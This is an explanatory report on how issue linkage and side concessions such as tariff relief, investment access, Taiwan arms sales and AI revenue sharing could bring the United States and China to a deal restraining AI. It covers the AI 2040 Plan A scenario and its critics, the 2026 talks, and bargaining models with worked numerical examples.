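# Linkage, side concessions and bargaining leverage in deals to restrain AI with a rival state

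## The deal, the rival and the state of US–China talks

An AI restraint deal is an agreement in which two or more states limit AI development or use that they could otherwise pursue. The United States and China matter most because their companies build nearly all of the most capable systems. Neither government has agreed to cap what its companies build, but the two began regular talks about AI risk in 2026. A research group outside government has drafted an agreement for them that goes much further.

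People who argue for a deal with a rival state to restrain AI usually think that AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe, and that a country that slowed down alone would hand the lead to its rival. A deal would let both slow down together, but only if the rival wants one too. If it doesn't, the state seeking the deal can offer something in another field, such as lower tariffs or a security assurance. Negotiators call this linkage, which means making agreement on one issue depend on agreement or conduct on another. A side concession is anything outside the restrained technology that a state gives in return for restraint. When it is money, it is called a side payment.

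### What a deal would limit

A limit has to apply to something the other side can count or test. Training compute, the computation used to make a model, is the easiest to count because it requires large numbers of specialised chips in large buildings. A deal could instead limit dangerous capabilities, such as hacking into computer networks or helping someone design a pathogen. That comes closer to the danger itself, but someone has to test each model, which can happen only after the model exists. A deal could also limit the pace of automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building their successors. Many people who fear losing control of AI worry about this most, because each improvement could speed up the next (an "intelligence explosion"). But this research happens inside companies, where outsiders see little of it.

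*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, touches on all three. The project is a group of forecasters around Daniel Kokotajlo, known for an earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. They recommend Plan A but do not predict that governments will follow it. In the scenario, superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because Washington and Beijing take decisive action.

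In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, sets out the terms. The two governments start by taking joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies design these chips and only a few factories make them, so the governments can require them to ship only to licensed customers and send auditors to check. The governments then look for the chips that already exist. Most are in data centers that are too large and use too much electricity to hide, and many of the others can be traced through sales records. The project estimates that this search would find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Finally, both countries move nearly all their chips into licensed data centers that the other side's auditors may inspect, with equipment that monitors what the chips are doing.

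Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek continue to train and sell models inside these centers, but under a ceiling on capability. The two governments raise the ceiling together and at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they hold it at roughly the level of the most gifted humans, and spend the following years using those systems to work out how to make stronger ones safe. Models on public sale are supposed to be bad at AI research, so that the ability to automate it doesn't become widely available.

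The United States gives up its lead, and China gives up the chance of overtaking it while the deal lasts. Both give up the privacy of their data centers and the freedom to let their companies train whatever they can afford. The project assumes that both sides will hide what they can. It calculates that a country training in secret on the missing 1.5 percent of chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, so the deal can survive some cheating. Those figures are the project's own estimates, and Alexander puts the monitoring equipment one to two years away from readiness. A government weighing the deal today would therefore have to take much of it on trust, even though the deal's main appeal is that neither side needs to trust the other.

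In the scenario, China has two reasons to sign. Its leaders share the American worries that AI is moving too fast, that it is disrupting society, and that nobody can rule out a catastrophe. They also expect to lose the race and prefer an enforced tie to second place. By 2029 the United States leads in both AI and compute, and its advantage in compute keeps widening the gap. Alexander says the project spent more time on China's motives than on almost any other part, because the scenario assumes that America acts wisely but requires every other country to act in its own interest.

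### Objections to Plan A as a bargain

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critical essay, argues that the project's Plan A is half of an agreement because it lacks a procedure for the countries to decide together what to permit and what to ban. The plan describes in detail how governments would see each other's compute. It also leaves each country able to destroy the other's compute, but only by losing its own, a standoff that the plan's supporters call mutually assured compute destruction (MACD).

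In an example the critic takes from the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, meaning AI that picks up new skills while in use. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want a ban because their safety checks depend on studying a model before its release. The president telephones Xi Jinping, they threaten and bargain, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. More generally, a practice is banned everywhere when a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power, considers it unsafe.

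The critic sees this as the same contest of power that existed before anyone signed, except that the parties are better informed. Agreements normally narrow that contest. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for instance, exists to reach outcomes different from those that power alone would produce. Failing to narrow the contest matters more here because a dispute could end in the destruction of a country's most valuable industry, and a government would want to know what happens between the first disagreement and that point. The standoff may also be asymmetrical, since Beijing could gain by triggering the destruction if China's economy came to depend on AI chips less than America's did. Warning of a dangerous AI project would rest on the judgement of experts who disagree, whereas radar can show both sides that nuclear missiles are in the air.

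The critic doubts that the omission is an accident. When two members disagree, neither has a majority, and any tie-breaking rule that suits Washington will probably not suit Beijing. Giving other countries a vote would let them decide the outcome whenever the two disagreed.

A member of the project replied in the comments that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would gladly adopt a better design, and thinks that transparency plus mutual vulnerability already improves on the present. The last point may well be right, but it doesn't answer the objection that governments would hesitate to sign. A deal that is better for the world than no deal can still fail to attract signatures if its terms are unpredictable.

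The essay also criticises the scenario for treating a complicated institution as a "point mass", an object with no internal parts. The project worries about the incentives of competing AI companies and proposes to put an intergovernmental body above them, but doesn't examine the incentives of the people who would run that body. The same criticism applies to the two governments, each of which the scenario largely presents as a single decision-maker. In November 2026 the US government was divided. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was frustrated with the Commerce Department, under Howard Lutnick, for delays in restricting certain chip exports to China. President Trump, about to fly to China, said he saw no sense in insulting his hosts just before arriving. A Chinese negotiator offered a concession by one of these men would have to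 consider whether the others would honour it.

### Why a rival would refuse, and why it might accept

The trailing state's first worry is that a deal would end its chance to catch up. How much it values that chance depends on how it rates its own prospects, and Plan A's critics have a strong point here. The essay puts the American lead in model quality at perhaps eight months, and lists fields where China is ahead, including batteries, solar panels, electricity generation, industrial robots and older types of semiconductor. A rising power with that record may not believe that it needs one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid ruin, even if it does. The project's member conceded that the argument that China would want a deal weakens considerably if China catches up, or fails to see that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But the United States would then have more reason to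 want one. The country that expects to fall behind is the more willing partner, so which country needs persuading may change from year to year.

Inspections can reveal sensitive information. Auditors who can confirm that a data center is not training a forbidden model may also learn how good the permitted models are and where the building is vulnerable. Even talks without inspectors reveal something. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials consider AI safety talks useful to Washington because they yield insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Officials in Beijing can read that argument too, and see what China would reveal by taking part.

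Slowing AI also means giving up some growth, at least compared with an unrestrained boom that ends well. Plan A answers that the careful path would still bring double-digit and even triple-digit annual growth in the 2030s. This helps only if the rival believes the forecast, and a government that doubts the warnings of catastrophe will probably doubt the growth forecast too.

Each government may also doubt that the other is complying. Counting chips reassures a government only while dangerous AI needs a lot of chips. A commenter on the project's announcement argued that researchers will probably find, and publish, a learning method efficient enough to run on modest hardware. Others replied that Plan A is meant to slow such progress, and that most of it depends on large-scale computing anyway. Another commenter noted that once both governments knew of such a method, each could run it without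 the other finding out. None of them has much evidence about how near such a discovery is, though the value of inspections depends on it.

But the rival also gains from a deal in two ways. Its people face less risk from an AI system escaping control, wherever it is built. The leader also holds back its AI development, which helps the rival more the further ahead the leader would otherwise have pulled.

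A little notation shows when these gains suffice. Let G be what the rival gains if the other side keeps the deal, p the probability it gives to that happening, and C what its own restraint costs it. All are measured against the no-deal outcome, which is what each side gets if talks fail. If the rival bears its costs either way but gains only when the other side complies, it will sign unaided when

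p × G > C.

In that case a side concession is unnecessary, but the rival has good reason to look reluctant and ask for one. If C is larger, the rival will refuse unless it is offered a concession worth at least C − p × G to it. The other state will offer that much only if it values the rival's restraint more than what it would give up.

Besides money and market access, better monitoring can therefore also close a shortfall. It raises p and may cost less, but it also raises C for a government with secrets to keep. Plan A rests on the hope that the left side is already larger for China. In Alexander's account, third countries that follow the rules receive data centers, access to the AI systems and a share of the new wealth, while China gets no reward beyond the deal itself. If the critic is right about Chinese confidence, the lack of a further reward for China is the part of the plan to revise,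 and a concession from outside AI is one way to do so.

### Linkage, offers and threats

The economist Giovanni Maggi's 2016 survey *Issue Linkage* distinguishes three ways states can tie issues together. In negotiation linkage, governments bargain over two subjects at once and accept or reject the result as a whole. A single agreement could, for example, commit China to a cap on training compute and the United States to tariff cuts. In enforcement linkage, a government answers a breach on one subject by withdrawing cooperation on another, so the United States might raise tariffs again if China turned inspectors away. In participation linkage, a government makes benefits or penalties in one field depend on whether another state joins an agreement. A group of countries might, for example, sell its best chips only to members of a restraint deal.

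A deal can have one of these without the others. If Washington makes a single large payment on the first day, it has used negotiation linkage to get a signature but has nothing to withdraw later. Lowering tariffs a step each year while inspections go well would help both to get the signature and to enforce the deal.

Linkage can also work through offers, which make agreement more attractive, or threats, which make refusal more painful. Either can persuade a rival that would otherwise refuse. A state has to deliver what it offered when the rival agrees. A threat burdens the state that made it mainly when the rival refuses, because the state must then carry out the punishment, which usually harms it too, or back down in public. A policy of "maximum pressure" relies on threats alone. Accepting an offer leaves the rival better off than if nobody had raised the subject, while a threat can leave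 it worse off whether it agrees or refuses.

The two sides often disagree about whether a proposed trade is an offer or a threat. Suppose Washington agrees to relax a chip restriction in return for Chinese restraint on AI. That looks like an offer if the restriction is years old and had another purpose, but Beijing will call it a threat if Washington imposed the restriction last month to have something to trade.

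### The talks between Washington and Beijing

China has tried to link AI safety to technology trade since the talks began. At the two governments' first official meeting on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, American officials raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation raised American export controls, which limit sales of AI chips and the machines that make them. Washington had said beforehand that it would not negotiate over its technology policies, and the meeting produced no agreement. In Lima that November, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This agreement ruled out a use of AI that neither side wanted, and it did not restrict AI development.

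At the Beijing summit of May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. The first session took place in September as part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry account carried by the state-media report *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). The same consultations covered mutual tariff cuts and new councils for trade and investment. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired the AI session, so the people who bargain over tariffs also handle AI and could easily arrange to trade a concession on one for a concession on the other. Neither government has publicly made a step on AI depend on a step on tariffs, so this isn't linkage yet.

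When Xi visited the White House on 25 September, the leaders agreed on a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which nearly match, though the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese one just refers to AI. Both give the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, and neither sets a limit. By the reasoning above, such measures should need no side concession because each side gives up very little, and neither government has announced one.

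The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech on 10 November in which Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. He also listed the trade measures being pursued alongside the AI talks, including tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

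Meanwhile, the dispute over chips intensified. On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centers in third countries. According to Head Topics, exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. Beijing threatened countermeasures. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

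The Shenzhen meeting produced one new agreement on AI, according to Bessent. He told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. On its face, this extends the Lima understanding from nuclear weapons to military operations in general. The evidence for it is thin. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account refers to keeping AI under human control but mentions no specific limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how it would check compliance, or whether a commander must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

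The two sides set the next AI session for 27 November, again under the trade consultations, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's United Daily News group. No public account of its results seems to have appeared by early December. On 1 December, China's Commerce Ministry issued a long complaint about American measures, including the limits on overseas computing power and on advanced semiconductors, according to 聯合新聞網's *美政府示警大陸投資風險 陸商務部批：惡意干涉中國內政*. The ministry said the measures aimed to hold back Chinese AI and went against the consensus between the two leaders. As in Geneva, Beijing is treating American conduct on chips as part of the same relationship in which it discusses AI risk, but it can now also appeal to summit agreements.

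The American government is not currently asking for restraint. Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* lists Washington's demands at Shenzhen as more Chinese purchases of farm goods, looser Chinese controls on rare-earth minerals and the release of two detained Americans. Trump said the same week that he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" AI. Some American politicians do want restraint, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, who called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development, but they do not run the talks. Plan A begins with a president who wants a deal and has to win over China, and that condition is also unmet in late 2026.

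Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

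## How adding a second issue can turn a refusal into an agreement

Suppose Washington wanted China to limit its AI development, and Beijing refused. If the two governments were talking only about AI, the talks would end there. Washington, in turn, would not open its market further to China if it saw no benefit to the United States in doing so. But a package deal, a single agreement covering both issues, can succeed where each proposal would fail alone, because each government gets something it values more than what it gives up.

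In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, the economists Tollison and Willett (1979) took this reasoning from the theory of market exchange. Most well-known proposals for linkage at the time seemed to come from governments trying to use their strength in one field to get their way in another. Tollison and Willett pointed out that linkage could also help states complete more agreements that benefit all of them.

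Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, treated the list of issues as something negotiators choose. By adding an issue, they can create a range of agreement, meaning a set of terms that both sides prefer to no deal. They can also use a new issue to win a one-sided gain or to destroy an existing range of agreement.

### An example with numbers

State A wants its rival, state B, to accept a restraint deal. The numbers in this example are invented and measure gains and losses relative to no deal, which counts as zero.

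The restraint deal gives A a gain of 6, after allowing for the cost of A's own restraint, and gives B a loss of 2. B refuses. A could also open its market to B's exports. Opening it completely would cost A 4 and be worth 5 to B. Opening a fraction x of it would cost A 4x and give B 5x. A wouldn't do this for nothing, so both proposals fail alone. Together they give

A: 6 − 4x
B: 5x − 2.

B accepts any x of at least 0.4, because its trade gain then covers its loss from restraint. A still gains 2 if it opens its market completely (x = 1), so the two can agree on any x from 0.4 to 1.

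A's and B's numbers don't have to be in the same unit, because the deal depends only on how each state values restraint relative to trade. To A, restraint is worth one and a half complete market openings (6 ÷ 4), while B would supply it for two-fifths of one (2 ÷ 5). If both states put the same relative value on the two issues, no exchange would leave both better off. A deal is possible even if B gains less from the concession than A loses. If A lost 5 from a complete opening and B gained only 4, B would accept from x = 0.5, and A would still gain at every point up to a complete opening.

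Knowing the range doesn't settle which terms the two sides will choose. A wants x close to 0.4 and B wants it close to 1. The mathematician John Nash proposed an answer in 1950, now called the Nash bargaining solution. Among all available agreements, it picks the one that makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible. Here that product is

(6 − 4x)(5x − 2) = −20x² + 38x − 12.

The product of the two sides' gains peaks where its slope, 38 − 40x, equals zero, at x = 0.95. A then gains 6 − 3.8 = 2.2, and B gains 4.75 − 2 = 2.75.

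The solution gives each side half of the most it could hope for. A would gain 4.4 if it could push B's gain down to zero, and it gets 2.2. B would gain 5.5 if it could push A's gain down to zero, which would take a concession one and a half times as large as the complete opening, and it gets 2.75. B's larger number doesn't mean that B got a better deal than A, because the solution doesn't depend on comparing their units. Doubling all of B's numbers would leave x at 0.95.

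Economists often use Nash's solution as a prediction because two well-informed, very patient negotiators who take turns making offers should end up close to it. Real negotiators may settle elsewhere in the range. The calculation also assumes the no-deal outcome is fixed, but a state can try to change it with threats.

A could also pay B in cash. If the numbers were billions of dollars, a little over 2 billion would be enough. But A could give B the same benefit by opening four-tenths of its market, which would cost A only 1.6 billion. A swap is cheaper than cash whenever the concession is worth more to the receiver than it costs the giver.

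Cash is also harder to defend politically. Voters who would accept a tariff cut, which lowers some of their own prices, would probably not accept a transfer of the same value to a rival's treasury. The rival could spend the money on weapons or more chips. And a state that pays others to stop an AI program gives them a reason to start one. Market access has some of the same problems, since the rival can tax its exporters' earnings, but it usually has supporters at home. States therefore exchange concessions on different issues more often than they pay cash.

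### When restraint costs too much

In 2001 the economists Ignatius Horstmann, James Markusen and Jack Robles asked when joining two issues helps both sides. In their model, two states negotiate over two issues, and each state cares more about a different one. In separate talks the states tend to compromise on each issue, so both get only part of what they care about most. In a package, each can give ground on the issue it cares less about in return for gains on the other. As long as both issues are worth settling separately, neither state does worse with a package, and usually both do better.

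AI restraint more closely resembles a case in which a state can only lose on one of the issues. The three economists give an example in which pollution flows into a large country from a neighbour a tenth of its size, and both countries charge 50 percent tariffs. The small country never gains from cleaning up, and the large one never gains from a mutual tariff cut, so separate talks change nothing. A package of free trade and a clean-up leaves the large country about 9 percent better off and the small one about 14 percent better off. A government therefore shouldn't refuse to discuss a subject just because it would lose on that subject alone.

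But this advice fails when one issue would be exceptionally burdensome for a state to settle. In separate talks, the state can refuse indefinitely to settle that issue and still sign an agreement on the other. In a package, refusing to settle one issue delays agreement on both. The other side can then use the state's wish for the second agreement to get its way on the first, and the state may end up worse off than if it had kept the issues separate.

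This gives a government a good reason to keep AI off a trade agenda. Washington and Beijing presumably both want the tariff cuts they were pursuing in November 2026. If Beijing expected to lose a lot by restraining AI, making the tariff cuts depend on restraint would put a useful agreement at risk. Washington would have the same worry if Beijing asked it for restraint.

In the example above, B can't lose in this way because A offers a trade agreement only in exchange for restraint, and B can always reject the package and get zero. But if restraint harms B enough, no package will satisfy both sides. In the table, only the size of that harm changes.

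| Cost of restraint to B | Smallest x that B accepts | Nash solution | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | x = 0.95 | 2.2 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 0.8 | x = 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.2 | no agreement | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | no agreement | 0 | 0 |

If B loses 6 from the restraint, the package fails because even a complete opening of A's market is worth only 5 to B. A can still get an agreement by asking for less restraint. Suppose half the restraint halves both A's benefit and B's loss, to 3 each. B then accepts if x is at least 0.6, and A gains as long as x is below 0.75.

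If B would lose 8 from full restraint, asking for less doesn't help. B would lose 4 from half the restraint, so it needs x to be at least 0.8, while A gains only if x is below 0.75. B values its freedom to develop AI too highly, compared with trade, to give up any fixed share of it in a deal that also benefits A. A would need to find a limit that takes much less from B relative to what A gains. A ban on training models to design pathogens might be one, since a government with no intention of training them would lose little.

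A government that regards AI leadership as vital may not give it up for any trade concession. Officials have a reason to call something vital when another state might offer concessions for it, so the word alone proves little. The outcome the government fears matters more. If it fears finishing second, a limit on both countries may protect what it regards as vital, as China's leaders conclude in Plan A.

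So the government's own forecast probably matters more than its rhetoric. If it regards leadership as vital and expects to win, market access won't persuade it. If it expects to lose, it may sign without a side concession. A side concession is most likely to change the decision of a government that thinks it has a fair chance of leading and would like to, but doesn't believe that everything depends on it.

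The order of negotiations matters too. Horstmann, Markusen and Robles also considered talks in which the states settle one issue and put that agreement into effect before turning to the other. In a simple case where neither issue makes either state worse off and the states' priorities differ enough, a package gives each state everything on the issue it cares about most. But if the states begin with one state's favourite issue, that state gets all of it. It can then wait in the second round because it already has what it wanted, so it also gets half of the other issue, leaving the other state with only half of what it cared about most.

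If China cares more about trade and the United States comes to care more about AI restraint, China should prefer to settle trade first, and the United States should insist on settling both together. The two countries are discussing tariff cuts but no limit on AI, so an American president who later wanted such a limit might find that the United States had already made some of its best concessions. The loss need not be permanent, since each renewal of the trade truce is another chance to link the two issues.

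### Choosing the second issue

The political scientist Ernst Haas, in *Why Collaborate?* (1980), distinguished between tactical and substantive linkage. A government uses tactical linkage when it joins unrelated subjects just to get a concession. Linkage is substantive when the parties believe the subjects are connected and that it makes little sense to settle them separately.

Trading soybean purchases for a cap on training compute would be tactical linkage. Negotiating the cap together with export controls on AI chips would be substantive linkage, because the chips supply the computing power that the cap would limit. Linkage is substantive only if both sides accept that the issues are connected. Chinese officials connected them in Geneva in 2024, but Washington wouldn't negotiate over export controls.

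A tactical package lasts only as long as both sides think the exchange is worthwhile. If China found a cheaper supplier of soybeans, it would have less reason to keep its side of the bargain. Officials who believe that the two issues belong together have another reason to keep them linked when the value of the exchange changes. But a closely related concession can undermine the restraint it is meant to secure. Selling China more advanced chips in return for a cap would make it easier for China to violate the cap secretly.

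Adding an issue can also destroy a range of agreement, as Sebenius warned. Suppose A insists that B settle a territorial dispute as well, which would be worth 1 to A but leave B worse off by 4. The package now gives A 7 − 4x and B 5x − 6. Even a complete market opening leaves B with a loss of 1, so B walks away, and A loses an agreement worth 2.2 by seeking 1 more. Agreement becomes possible again if A drops the territorial demand.

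The effects of linkage are harder to predict when more countries are negotiating. Conconi and Perroni (2001), in *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*, modelled countries that trade, pollute one another's air and water, and can sign separate agreements with different partners. They then required each agreement to cover several subjects at once. Depending on the circumstances, this rule made wide cooperation easier, made it harder or made no difference. Insisting on linking everything is therefore a poor general policy, even for a government that would gain from linking two particular issues.

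### Finding out what the other side wants

In the example, A and B know each other's numbers. Real negotiators have to guess them, and each side has a reason to mislead the other. If A convinces B that a complete market opening would cost A 6 instead of 4, the Nash solution falls from x = 0.95 to x = 0.7. A's true gain rises from 2.2 to 3.2, and B's falls from 2.75 to 1.5.

But if both sides do this, they can lose the agreement. Suppose A claims it can't go above x = 0.6, and B claims it can't go below 0.7. The true range still runs from 0.4 to 1, but the claims don't overlap. Unless one side backs down, the talks fail even though many terms would have suited both.

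A second issue can make honesty more attractive. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) starts from a bargaining model with one issue, where private assurances that a state can give without sacrificing anything convey no information, because every state wants the other to think it determined. With two or more issues, states can sometimes communicate which one matters more to them. If Beijing tells Washington that it cares more about trade than about AI, it invites Washington to give way on trade and press harder on AI. A government that secretly cared more about AI would be taking a risk by claiming to care more about trade, which makes the claim somewhat believable.

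McKibben (2008), in *The Effects of Issue Linkage on State Bargaining Strategies*, came to a similar conclusion and tested it. She calls states' interests "offsetting" when the states prioritize different issues, and more offsetting the further apart those priorities are. The states may want opposite things on every issue, as long as each can give way where it cares less. In her model, states with more offsetting interests are more likely to reveal them truthfully, and can then look for trades instead of fighting over each issue separately.

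McKibben interviewed representatives of European Union member states and turned their accounts of negotiations into a statistical dataset. She also studied three negotiations closely. The talks on the Services Directive, a law on cross-border services, were especially useful because the governments' interests became offsetting only in the second phase, and their bargaining changed too. Both the statistics and the cases supported her argument.

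European negotiators work in unusually favourable conditions, though. They meet constantly, and the European Commission drafts the proposals that determine which issues come up together. The United States and China have to choose the issues themselves, with much less contact and much more suspicion. Their priorities also may not offset each other. If both governments care more about AI than about anything else they could trade, they have little incentive to be candid, according to McKibben's reasoning, and a second issue won't help much.

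Even when both sides negotiate honestly, someone has to draft the package, get it approved, inspect the restraint and administer the concession. If this work reduces each side's gain by 2 in the example, the range of x that both would accept shrinks from 0.4–1 to 0.8–1. If the reduction is 2.5, the range disappears, because B then needs x to be at least 0.9 and A can't go above 0.875.

Sebenius also says that unintended complexity, unforeseen connections between issues and organisational problems can upset such a calculation. Organisational problems are easy to imagine in Washington, given the Treasury's quarrel with the Commerce Department over chip exports. A package covering trade and AI would need officials in both fields to cooperate, and some of them would be giving up their own policy so that a colleague could have an agreement.

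### Evidence from alliance negotiations

It is difficult to study whether economic offers help states reach agreements in practice, because failed negotiations leave fewer records than treaties do. Even if many signed treaties included trade provisions, that wouldn't show that the provisions had helped, since failed talks might have included trade offers just as often.

Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work*, collected records of failed alliance negotiations and combined them with an existing database of alliance treaties. He then used a statistical method called matching to compare negotiations in which someone offered a trade agreement with otherwise similar ones in which nobody did. He found that between 1860 and 1945, trade offers substantially raised the chance of an alliance.

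The best-known figure comes from Poast's dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, which puts the increase at 36 percentage points for the same period. An economic offer would have raised a negotiation's chance of success from 40 percent to 76 percent, for instance.

Matching can only account for differences that the researcher has measured. A government might offer trade only once it senses that an alliance is within reach, which would make the offer look more effective than it was. It might also offer trade only when the talks are going badly, which would hide some of the benefit. The study is good evidence that economic offers helped, but the 36-point figure is imprecise.

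This evidence also concerns prospective allies. In his later book, *Arguing About Alliances* (2019), Poast argues that alliance talks depend mainly on whether the states have compatible war plans. When the plans clash, the talks are more likely to fail if the states also have attractive alternatives to the alliance. Fuhrmann, Kim and colleagues (2021) discuss the book's argument and its limits in *Roundtable XII-7*. States with compatible plans already agree on whom they might fight and how, so a trade offer only has to settle what remains. Rivals lack that initial agreement because they make war plans against each other.

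One reviewer, Brett Ashley Leeds, notes that Poast studies states that have already said they want an alliance. Poast doesn't explain which states start talking. Starting talks may be the harder step for AI restraint, and by late 2026 Washington and Beijing hadn't taken it.

Another reviewer, Tongfi Kim, questions how far evidence from before 1945 applies to later periods. Nuclear weapons have since changed what alliances are for, and the end of the colonial empires may have changed the connection between trade and alliances. He also points out that some states sign because they are desperate. Unlike China today, Japan was under American-led occupation when it negotiated its 1951 security treaty with the United States, and the talks were tied to the occupation's end.

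Rivals also care about who gains more, because opening a market to a rival strengthens a competitor instead of a friend. Suppose A and B measure their gains in the same unit, and each subtracts half of the other's gain from its own. A's result becomes 7 − 6.5x and B's becomes 7x − 5, so B now needs an x of at least 0.71 instead of 0.4. If each subtracts all of the other's gain, one side's net gain is the other's net loss, and no package can please both. Most of the states in Poast's data cared far less than that about each other's gains, so his estimate probably overstates what an economic offer would achieve between rivals.

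## What could be offered in exchange for AI restraint

A state that pays a rival for restraint doesn't want to strengthen it in the process. A good side concession therefore passes four tests:

1. The rival values it more than it costs the giver.
2. It doesn't feed the capability that the deal restrains.
3. The giver can deliver it in stages.
4. The giver can withdraw it after a breach.

The first test follows the market-opening example, where A lost only 4 by making a concession worth 5 to B. The other three tests protect the giver if the rival cheats, because some concessions do the giver little harm while a deal lasts but great harm once it breaks.

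Let k be what a concession costs the giver while the deal holds, q the chance that the rival breaks the deal, d the harm the concession would then do in the rival's hands, and w the share that the giver can take back in time. The expected cost is

k + q × (1 − w) × d.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the concession is AI chips and the sale earns the giver 1, so k is −1. The rival has a one-in-five chance of breaking the deal, in which case the chips would do harm of 20. If the giver can't take any back, the expected cost is −1 + 0.2 × 20 = 3. If it can disable nine-tenths of them, the expected cost is −1 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 20 = −0.6, a net gain. So how a state delivers a concession can matter as much as what it gives. The formula probably still understates the cost of giving chips, because a rival that has received more of them also has more to gain from a breach.

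### Trade, investment and Taiwan

Tariff relief does well on all four tests. Chinese exporters gain sales and American buyers pay less. Washington can cut tariffs on one group of goods at a time and raise them again after a breach, though American importers would suffer as well. Higher export earnings could in principle pay for AI development, but Chinese AI companies don't seem to be short of money. David Feith notes in a June 2026 text for the Hudson Institute that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly named limited access to advanced chips as their main constraint.

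Washington is already granting tariff relief without asking for AI restraint in return. Some relief has yet to be granted, since CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) described the tariff deal as unfinished in November. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that the two governments may prefer to begin with something easy, such as farm trade, to build trust. Starting there may help relations, but it would leave less to offer in exchange for a limit on AI.

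Investment access is a less obvious concession. In *Chips and Soybeans*, a September 2025 ChinaFile discussion among China specialists, contributors suggested that Washington might allow more Chinese investment in American electric-vehicle and battery production. China's battery makers would gain customers and the United States would gain factories, and neither would help Chinese AI much. A Chinese company also couldn't move its American factory home, so Washington would have leverage over it. Knowing this, the company may decide not to build. The receiver of a concession will give less in return if it is easy to withdraw.

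American investment in Chinese AI companies would be a different matter, because it would bring them expertise and contacts as well as money.

Security concessions, especially limits on American arms sales to Taiwan, may be worth more to Beijing than any of this. According to one ChinaFile contributor, by September 2025 the Trump administration had effectively refused to let Taiwan's president pass through New York, halted a visit to Washington by its defence minister, and declined to approve a $400 million arms package. The contributor thought the United States had received little or nothing in return. Washington hadn't publicly made these steps conditional on anything, so it had no agreed concession to claim from Beijing.

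Washington could hold back arms sales to Taiwan one at a time and resume them if Beijing broke the deal, but Taiwan would not recover the years it needed to receive the weapons and train with them. Taiwan also makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. If weaker defences let Beijing coerce the island, China could gain influence over the supply that an AI deal is meant to control. A concession that seems unrelated to AI could therefore still fail the second test. It is also open to the objection that Washington would be trading away a partner's security.

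### Sharing AI and its benefits

A state could also offer a share in what the permitted AI produces. At a minimum, a deal can let states keep using existing AI products. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training but preserve access to current applications. This reduces what states give up by accepting restraint, but it doesn't add a reward.

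Plan A goes further with a rule called Total Research Transparency, which the blogger hardlyworking1 describes in *Executive summary*. Leading AI companies would publish their algorithms and provide access to their models, but keep the weights private. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. Chinese companies could then learn from everything the Americans had discovered.

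In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that Plan A attracts Beijing with the terms Washington is most likely to reject, namely access to algorithms, time to catch up and an eventual position near the technological frontier. But a deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment with inspections added.

Algorithms also do badly on the second and fourth tests. Better ones let a developer get more from each chip, and nobody can take them back once they are published. Access to a finished model through the internet is safer because the provider can close the account, but customers can still use the model's answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation. The U.S. government already accuses Chinese companies of this, according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing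 the Frontier* (2026). The value of model access also depends on the size of the American lead, so if Chinese models are only a few months behind, Beijing won't give up much for it.

A share of AI revenue may be more useful. *Introducing Plan A* points out that if America's economy grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, America's would be about nine times bigger after ten years, and America could crush its rival. The paper's scenario confines AI-driven growth to zones that all parties monitor. An annual payment tied to AI revenue would also address the fear of falling that far behind, and the payer could stop it after a breach. It would still be a politically difficult cash transfer to a rival.

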